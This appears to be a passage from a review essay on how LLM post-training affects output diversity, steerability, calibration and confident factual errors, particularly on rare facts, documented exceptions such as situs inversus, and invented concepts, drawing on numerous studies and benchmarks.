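Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse mainly to typicality bias in preference data. Yet in their test, imitation training removed 24.6 points of variety and preference training removed 10. In these three model families, theories about rewards explain only what happened to the variety that remained after imitation training. In Think and Tulu, that was less than half of the original. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained all three families, so other developers' models may follow a different pattern.

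### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making errors also stops making a variety of errors. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all replies (D_a) and once over the correct ones (D_c). The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is then

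(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a).

They report that this share is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions about things like format, and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Their detailed scores give higher figures for the finished Instruct model:

| Task | Base: all replies / correct only | Instruct: all replies / correct only | Share that is narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
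| IFEval | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

For Think, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The reported 38% for MBPP may instead be the share that comes from removing errors. Either way, that share depends strongly on the task. Removing errors accounted for nearly all the lost variety on HumanEval and almost none on IFEval.

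The two columns describe different sets of problems, which weakens the comparison. Each column includes only problems to which the model gave at least two correct replies, and the base model solved fewer problems than Instruct, presumably easier ones. "Narrowing" also has a limited meaning here, since a model could lose all the variety measured without losing any facts. Correct replies to a mathematics problem all contain the same number and differ only in wording and method, and on IFEval any text that follows the instructions is correct.

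Pass@16, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in 16 replies, is a more direct measure of whether correct answers disappear. The next table compares it with accuracy on one reply.

| Task | Base: 1 reply | Base: 16 replies | Instruct: 1 reply | Instruct: 16 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 56% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| MATH-Algebra | 50% | 76% | 71% | 81% |
| MATH-Geometry | 21% | 50% | 43% | 63% |
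| MBPP | 24% | 54% | 38% | 53% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 29% | 8% | 20% |

On mathematics and code, post-training made the first reply much more reliable, and pass@16 rose or stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning alone did not consistently reduce pass@16 either. During that stage, pass@16 on geometry went from 55% to 63% for Instruct and from 62% to 60% for Think. This fits the small experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which pass@32 fell after training on majority votes but not after training on true answers.

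Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a loss of rarer solutions. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, so a model could lose it with little effect on the results in the table. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models overtook models trained with verifiable rewards once both had many attempts.

TruthfulQA is the exception, and it matters most for rare valid cases. Its questions invite a popular misconception, so a false answer is more common than the true one. Pass@16 fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.6% for Instruct and 19.3% for Think, but stayed between 27.5% and 30.6% for the RL-Zero models. Imitation and preference training seem to have removed some true answers that the base model could produce. But the scores are suspiciously low. If the marking rejected true answers in unexpected wording, a model with less varied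 wording would have fewer chances to match the accepted answer, even with the same factual knowledge.

Majority voting also depends on variety. Voting over 16 replies raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's replies already agreed. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to models converging on the misconception.

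### Models that vary too much

A base model is not necessarily the right standard, because it may be more varied than the people whose answers it is supposed to represent. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard instead. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the human answers:

R = Σ qᵢ² / Σ pᵢ²,

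where qᵢ is how often the model gives answer i and pᵢ is how often people do. Above 1, the model is too narrow, and below 1 it is too varied, or *over-dispersed*. If people split 90 to 10 between two answers and the model splits 99 to 1, R is 0.98/0.82, or 1.20. If the model splits 60 to 40, R is 0.63.

The study tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were clearly too narrow. On programming problems, where a measure of similarity between programs replaced exact matching, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did. However, some of that extra variety may have been errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

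To explain why a model can miss in either direction, Skobelev and colleagues average over many training runs. Let b be the difference between the average model distribution and the human one. Then

average R = 1 + (variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / Σ pᵢ².

The first two terms in the bracket can only make a model look narrower. The third is negative when the model gives the common human answers too little probability. In the 60/40 example, b is −0.3 for the common answer and +0.3 for the rare one. With no variance between runs, the bracket is 0.18 − 0.48 = −0.30, so R is again 0.63.

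More training on human answers brought the models' ratios closer to 1, whether the models had started too narrow or too varied. Imitation therefore doesn't inherently reduce variety, which supports the idea that Olmo 3 Think's training examples were the problem. The theory also implies that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

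A ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers. If people split 90 to 10 and the model reverses the split, both have a collision probability of 0.82. A model can also drop an answer that one in 10,000 people give and still have a ratio of about 1.0002.

### Default answers and steerability

A model that never gives a certain answer by default may still give it when the prompt calls for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes *default collapse*, in which a model's ordinary replies concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of *steerability*, the ability to adopt another perspective when told to. For example, a model that recommends meat dishes by default can still be useful to vegans if it changes its suggestions when they mention their diet.

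The experiment used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. After a small part of the first pass through the imitation data, the models chose the trained side almost every time.

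As training continued, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. This happened with imitation, RLHF and DPO, and the decline was greater with a weaker KL penalty. The decline came later in free writing, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to identify the other side's answer or identified it but refused to give it. They showed each model a description of a perspective and asked which action matched it. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too. Outright refusals were less common.

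But a small amount of training brought the ability back. Recognition and steerability were both close to zero in the final Llama models, and both rose above 90% on new questions after training on recognition questions alone. The models also largely kept their trained default. Some of the recovery may have come from practice with the format, since the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, but such brief training is unlikely to have taught the models six cultural dimensions from scratch.

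In a medical question, a note that the patient's organs are mirrored works like a steering instruction. "Lower right" is a sensible default for appendix pain as long as the note still changes the answer to "lower left". The experiment shows how one-sided training could stop the note from changing the answer, but it used deliberately extreme training and questions with no correct answer, so ordinary post-training may do much less damage.

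### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose *Verbalized Sampling*, which requires no training. The user prompts the model to give five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, the user requests responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10.

The proposed explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for a joke about coffee, it gives the most typical joke, and in the paper's example it gave the same pun about a mugging five times. If the prompt asks for a set of jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a set, which has to contain different jokes.

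Semantic distance rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one piece of writing at a time, and human raters also found the results more varied. However, asking for a list without probabilities produced much of the same gain. The table shows averages across models, with semantic distance as a percentage in the first three rows.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
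| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The plain list accounts for about 60% of the improvement on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. The last row comes from 40 factual questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". With 100 responses per question, the models found 10% of the valid answers when asked for one at a time and 64% when asked for lists. Asking for probabilities as well raised the share by only three points. The probabilities are useful mainly for creative writing, where lowering the probability threshold in the prompt also made one model's responses more varied.

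For these questions, at least, post-training had not erased the missing answers. When asked directly for a state, the models named California 95% of the time, although they could name others. But the questions required no specialist knowledge, so the result does not show that asking for lists recovers obscure facts. The share of correct answers also fell from 100% to 96% with lists.

The often-quoted figure that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity comes from the Tulu 3 test with poems, and is measured by semantic distance after DPO. Direct requests kept 23.8%. These percentages compare amounts of variety, so they do not show that the base model would have written the recovered poems. Some of the base model's variety may also have been poor writing, which would not be worth recovering.

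Asking for more answers lowers their quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, gave 18 open models requests with many acceptable answers and collected 50 answers to each. With a model chosen at random, asking for all possible answers instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers further down a list tended to be worse.

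Liu and colleagues also propose a measure called *diversity coverage*, which adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. The best model had only one billion parameters and scored 23.8%. It gave 42.6 distinct answers of average quality 3.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.8% with 24.2 distinct answers of average quality 5.0. A user who wants a few good alternatives might prefer Sonnet's answers. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33.0%, so different models do well on different requests. Consulting a second model may therefore help when the first offers little variety.

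Karouzos and colleagues are much more pessimistic about prompting. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse alone, because training has built it into the model's weights. As evidence, they say that making Think skip its reasoning recovered no variety on any task, but their own scores show large increases on two kinds of summary. For summaries of Reddit posts, semantic distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, as a judge model rated them better than the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

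Skipping the reasoning is a very different change from asking for a list. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 separate replies to an ordinary prompt, so the model could not see its other replies and avoid repeating them, as it can when writing a list. Separate replies measure what a user is likely to get from a single request, while a list measures what the model can produce when variety is part of the task. A model can therefore do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

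The tasks also differ in how many answers are acceptable. Poems, jokes and US states have many, and a list can include more of them. A mathematics problem or a question about one patient has a single correct answer, so a list may contain it but leaves the user to pick it out. The claim that prompting alone cannot repair the loss is still compatible with the poem results, where about a third of the base model's variety did not return. It is too strong for the factual lists, where changing the request alone raised coverage from 10% to 64%.

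## Confidence in wrong answers after post-training

For rare valid cases, high confidence in a wrong answer is more dangerous than low variety. A model that gives the same answer 16 times has low variety, but this does no harm if the answer is right. Suppose two models wrongly place appendix pain on the lower right in a patient with mirrored organs, one with 55% confidence and the other with 97%. A hospital that sends every answer below 95% confidence to a doctor would catch the first model's mistake but miss the second's.

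"Confidence" can mean the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, a percentage it writes in its reply, or its tendency to give an answer instead of "I don't know". Researchers measure all three, and training can change one without changing the others.

### Expected calibration error

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

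ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers and two bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 75% | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points |
| 75% or more | 60 | 90% | 42 (70%) | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.14. Most of it comes from overconfidence in the upper bin.

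A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. This model got 68% of its answers right, so it would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer 68% confidence. Rare exceptions also barely affect ECE. A model that says every patient's appendix is on the right, with 99.99% confidence, is almost perfectly calibrated even though it is confidently wrong about every patient whose organs are mirrored.

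### Confident errors before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five base models with their developers' post-trained versions. The models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered 12,509 factual questions from PopQA, built from a database of facts about people, places and works, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The paper measures confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A *confident error* below is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

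| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Increase | ECE | Confident answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1 times | 0.097 → 0.378 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4 times | 0.042 → 0.400 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7 times | 0.018 → 0.262 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0 times | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
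| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8 times | 0.066 → 0.371 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. They also gave many more confident correct answers, so the error rate among confident answers, shown in the last column, is a fairer comparison. Answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did. Their error rates were three to ten times higher, which is a smaller increase than in the raw counts but still serious.

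The automatic marking seems sound. Two annotators checked 500 of the answers marked as confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so the automatic check rarely marked an unusual but true answer as wrong.

The size of the effect for any one model is much less certain, because the paper contains two sets of results that don't match. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise by a factor of 35 in the main results, but by a factor of 10 (from 92 to 924) in a breakdown by dataset. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main results, but the breakdown implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. Both sets still show confident errors increasing at least tenfold in every model.

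### Which stage adds the confidence

Huang and colleagues also tested the public intermediate versions of Tulu 3 8B.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| After imitation | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

Imitation added 195 of the 789 extra errors, DPO added 363, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 231. In the larger Tulu 3 model, by contrast, imitation removed most of the variety in poems, and reinforcement learning removed almost none. The two tests used different tasks and model sizes, but they suggest that less varied output and overconfidence are separate effects with partly different causes.

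Slocum and colleagues describe how a small β exaggerates the majority's preference, which helps explain why preference training would increase confidence without improving accuracy. If the majority's choice is correct on 80 of 100 questions like the earlier example, with even starting odds and an 80/20 split among raters, the model is perfectly calibrated at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it is almost certain of the majority's choice every time but still right on only 80 questions. Its ECE rises from zero to 0.20, and it is just as confident on the 20 questions the majority got wrong as on the rest.

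Soft preference learning, a proposed remedy, improved calibration on multiple-choice tests. In theory, it can make a model's probabilities match the share of raters who prefer each answer, but for obscure facts that share may be a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be true.

### Rare entities

Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, a range wide enough to include subjects that aren't obscure. The difference between the two question sets is easier to interpret. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, 21% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong, compared with 9% on TriviaQA.

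Often the wrong answer was a more prominent or typical example than the correct one. Qwen3-8B, for instance, gave Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, as the province's capital with 98.7% confidence. The capital is Regina. Huang and colleagues put 32% of the errors they audited in this category. In another 44%, the answer was closely related in topic to the correct one.

They then looked for the true answer in the model's ranking of possible first tokens, using 500 confident errors from each of two models:

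| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true answer | Ranked below 100th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 6% |

A token ranked 42nd in a vocabulary of 32,768 is near the top, but its probability is tiny. If the wrong answer's first token has a probability of 0.95, the 42nd-ranked token has a probability of at most 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. It would be missing from at least 99% of groups of eight samples, so reinforcement learning would almost never reward it.

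Huang and colleagues describe the true answer as suppressed. For rare facts, though, their evidence fits at least as well with the model never having learned the answer and being overconfident in a wrong one. Among confident errors, the true answer's first token ranked highest about as rarely in the base version of Mistral-7B (4.1%) as in the post-trained version (3.8%). If post-training had pushed known facts down the ranking, the base model should have done better.

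Asking the model again seldom exposes these errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated its false answer in 68% of new samples and gave the true one in 7%. If such a question appeared in training on consensus rewards, the false answer would usually win the vote and earn the reward.

This tendency to repeat wrong answers also undermines *semantic entropy*, which detects errors by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the model is unsure. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Huang and colleagues do not break these two scores down by model or dataset, so the scores are less reliable than the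 error counts.

Some of the uncertainty survives in the probabilities. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the entropy of the model's final probabilities scored 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. This is a weak signal. When Huang and colleagues used it to discard the least certain fifth of Mistral's confident answers, accuracy on the rest rose only from 74.6% to 77.7%.

Supplying the correct fact worked better, but Mistral-7B still got about three in ten questions wrong when Huang and colleagues gave it a passage or database entry containing the right answer. These were all questions it had earlier answered wrongly with high confidence. They did not run the same test on errors it had made with low confidence, so confidence may not be the cause. The result is still worrying for patients whose files mention an exception, because a model might overlook it.

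### Prompts and the 95% threshold

The base models received an instruction and two solved examples before each question, while the post-trained models received the instruction in their usual chat format. Some of the difference could therefore come from the prompt. To check, Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting for three models and counted confident errors again:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
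| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 (13.7 times the base) |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 (6.0 times) |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 (4.1 times) |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so the weights matter, but the format mattered more for Qwen and Llama. These numbers don't support the introduction's claim that changes in the models' weights account for the vast majority of the increase.

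Even in this comparison, the prompts differed. The plain prompt for the post-trained models contained only the question, without the instruction or the solved examples, although Huang and colleagues call the prompts identical. It is hard to say which way this biases the result.

An answer can also meet the 95% threshold even if one token had a low probability, because confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives the first token of a ten-token name a probability of 0.6 and the other nine a probability of 1, its confidence is 0.6^(1/10), or 0.95, and a wrong name would count as a confident error. In longer sentences, ordinary words with many alternatives lower the average. One Mistral model's confident errors dropped from 186 to 13 after imitation, largely because it had started to answer in full sentences.

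The main test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This removes chance from the comparison, but most users receive sampled answers. At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B repeated its confident errors 44% of the time, compared with 68% under greedy decoding, but the correct answer still appeared in only 12% of samples.

### Limiting the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss on a pair is

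−log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The slope of the loss −log σ(βΔ) with respect to βΔ is −σ(−βΔ). Its magnitude is 0.5 when βΔ is 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. It shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so repeated training on one pair widens the gap Δ indefinitely, whether or not anything the model has learned justifies it. This applies only to the pairs in the training data, and experiments are needed to determine whether the extra confidence spreads to other questions.

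Their remedy, BDM-DPO, replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

M = 3.8 × exp(−H/log V),

where H is the entropy of the reference model's first token and V is the size of the vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling, the pair has no further effect on training. The ceiling is 3.8 if the reference model is certain and 1.4 if it finds every token equally likely, so in principle the model gains less confidence where it knew less to begin with. In practice the adjustment is slight. The reference model's average entropy on the test questions was about 0.9, which gives a ceiling of 3.5. In a trial on 2,000 questions, a fixed ceiling left 142 confident errors and the adaptive versions left 138 to 143, compared with 153 for ordinary DPO. Having a limit seems to matter more than how it varies.

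The main experiment started from the post-trained Mistral-7B and used 3,000 preference pairs:

| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO: confident errors | Accuracy | BDM-DPO: confident errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth pass of a deliberate stress test. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. The model had 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and BDM-DPO never removed more than 135 of them, so it is a good safeguard against overtraining but leaves most existing overconfidence in place. BDM-DPO brought no benefit with Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO did not inflate the margin.

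### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that overconfidence can also come from the way developers grade answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Developers who choose models by their test scores will end up with models that guess.

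Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c/(1 + c).

The break-even confidence is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% if it loses 3 and 90% if it loses 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is above it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions about rare facts and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers every question, it gets 43 right and 57 wrong on average. Ordinary grading gives it 43 points, three more than if it had said "I don't know" to the 60 it was unsure of. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores −14, while saying "I don't know" still scores 40.

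Verifiable rewards of 1 or 0 have the same flaw. If one guess in a group of eight happens to be right, training reinforces it and makes the other seven replies less likely, including any "I don't know".

### Rewards for calibration

A reward can pay for honest confidence as well as correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mentioned earlier for its contrast between log loss and the usual reward, has the model write a confidence q after its answer and adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome:

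reward = c − (q − c)², with c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence, and −0.33 if it states 95%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

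This second property depends on the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with p = 0.3 would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn more, at 0.

In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy. Calibration also improved on types of questions the model had not trained on.

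However, calibration rewards, like the plain reward for correctness, give a model little incentive to handle rare exceptions well. If a model states 99% confidence when it should state 50% on one question in 10,000, its average reward falls by only 0.000024, so it would have to learn caution about exceptions mainly from other questions.

### Guessing in current models

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark with an argument much like that of Kalai and colleagues. The benchmark asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer costs nothing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the current version, the "hallucination rate" is

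wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + unanswered).

This is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. It measures how readily the model guesses, regardless of how much it knows.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models guess far less. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon two weeks earlier. Carbon's rate falls to 4% at medium reasoning effort.

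All of these models have gone through post-training, so it does not inevitably cause frequent guessing. The rate of guessing can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark dropped its easiest questions in October, so these two figures are not strictly comparable with the later 59%. The companies have not published enough about their training to show what made the difference.

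A model can guess often and still know a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answers correctly. Fable gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, which means it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore guesses wrongly on roughly 57% of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it still leads the ranking because there are so few of those questions. At the other extreme, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guesses wrongly on only 8% of the questions it can't answer correctly.

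A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will withhold a correct answer about a rare fact if it is only 60% confident in it. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. The instruction eliminated 75% of the model's confident errors, but also 35% of the correct answers it had given with equal confidence.

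## Testing models on rare facts and documented exceptions

Because a model can avoid errors by withholding correct answers, counting its wrong answers is not enough to show how well it handles rare valid cases. A model can fail on them in three ways:

| Failure | Example | How to pass a test of this failure alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Substitution*: giving the typical answer in place of the rare one | Placing appendix pain on the lower right in a patient with mirrored organs | Always give the unusual answer |
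| *Denial*: treating a real rare thing as nonexistent | Claiming that nobody has mirrored organs | Believe everything |
| *Acceptance*: treating an invented thing as real | Describing the symptoms of a made-up disease | Doubt everything |

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each on whether a particular rare disease exists, and all the diseases are real. A model that always answers yes scores 100%. If the test also includes 100 invented diseases, that model scores 50%, and so does one that always answers no. A test of whether models substitute the usual answer for a valid exception needs a similar balance, with ordinary patients as well as exceptional ones.

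### When doubt is reasonable

A model that denies a rare case is mistaken only when there is good evidence for that case. Suppose a patient's record reports situs inversus, which affects about one person in 10,000. Assume that records never miss a real case but wrongly report the condition in one in 1,000 people who don't have it.

Among a million people, 100 have situs inversus, and all 100 have a report of it. About 1,000 of the others have a false report. The probability that a person with one report has the condition is therefore

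100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Now suppose that a second, independent record has the same error rate. It confirms all 100 real cases but repeats only about one of the 1,000 false reports, so the probability rises to

100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 99%.

The condition's frequency makes little difference to this pattern. *Situs inversus totalis with carcinoma of gastric cardia* (Pan, Zhong and colleagues, 2012) puts the frequency between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 20,000 births. Across that range, one report raises the probability of the condition to between 5% and 20%, and two reports raise it to at least 98%.

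Whether the reports are independent matters much more. If a clerk copied the second report from the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 9%. If staff copy one false report in ten, about 100 of the 1,000 errors appear twice, and the probability with two reports is only 50%.

It is therefore reasonable for a model to treat a single unconfirmed report of situs inversus as doubtful. But the calculation is about one patient. It gives no reason to doubt that the condition exists, which doctors have confirmed with scans and operations. Doubt is also unjustified when the question says that a scan has confirmed the mirrored organs. None of the tests described below varies the number of independent reports, so they don't show whether models' answers depend on the evidence in this way.

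### How researchers measure rarity

Facts that appear only a few times in the training text are called *long-tail knowledge*. The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is a document count, the number of training documents that mention its subject, or that mention the subject and the answer together. This requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. Counting is also difficult because a name can refer to several things, and the same thing can go by different names. *LMEnt* (2025) found that searching for mentions of an entity worked better than searching for its name as a string of letters.

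Page views are easier to obtain. Researchers often use them with PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues released in 2023. A subset of 1,399 PopQA questions about rare subjects is still in use, but papers report different cut-offs for it. *Co-LMLM* (2026) gives the cut-off as 100 views a month, while *KARLA* (2026) gives it as 100 views a week, which is about four times as many. Other studies count entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *TailNLG* (2026) combined this count with the number of Wikipedia pages about the subject, and found that models were more uncertain when processing text about rare subjects.

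Page views and Wikidata counts measure the popularity of a subject, but a popular subject can still have obscure facts. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, point out that whether a person is alive is much more widely known than where they died. A condition can also be rare in people but well documented. Doctors publish case reports about situs inversus, for example, precisely because it is unusual.

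Early studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, both from 2023, found that models make up more about a concept when it is rarer in their training text, according to *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that accuracy does not fall in proportion to frequency and that rare facts take disproportionately more data to learn.

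Newer models still have this weakness, but in different forms. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three popularity groups by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of known facts that it produced, rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, stayed between 75% and 79%. GPT-5.4 therefore left out more facts about obscure subjects but was not much less accurate about them. Across the same groups, DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 26% to 36% and its precision from 51% to 63%. Llama 4 Scout's recall was only 6% to 8% in every group.

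### Concepts that do not exist

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench to test for acceptance. It contains 62,411 invented concepts made by recombining parts of real ones. For technical terms, they replaced some of the words with other words or with blends. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events and works, they joined a common pattern to a more specific phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

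They then searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and kept only the concepts with no exact match. The lack of a match can't prove that a concept doesn't exist. A web search on a subset flagged 4.6% as real, but removing these did not change the findings.

Some questions asked whether a concept exists, while others assumed it does and asked what it means, when it began or where it is found. A judge model marked a reply as a hallucination if it answered the question instead of abstaining. The table shows the hallucination rates for about 1,000 invented terms.

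| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

All seven models made more errors when the question assumed that the term was real, and most made far more. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised an invented term when asked whether it existed, but when asked what the terms meant, it gave meanings for two in five. Neither larger nor specialised models were reliably better. On invented medical terms, the medical model MedGemma 4B had an error rate of 47%, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B, but the medical model BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model, at 76% compared with 67%.

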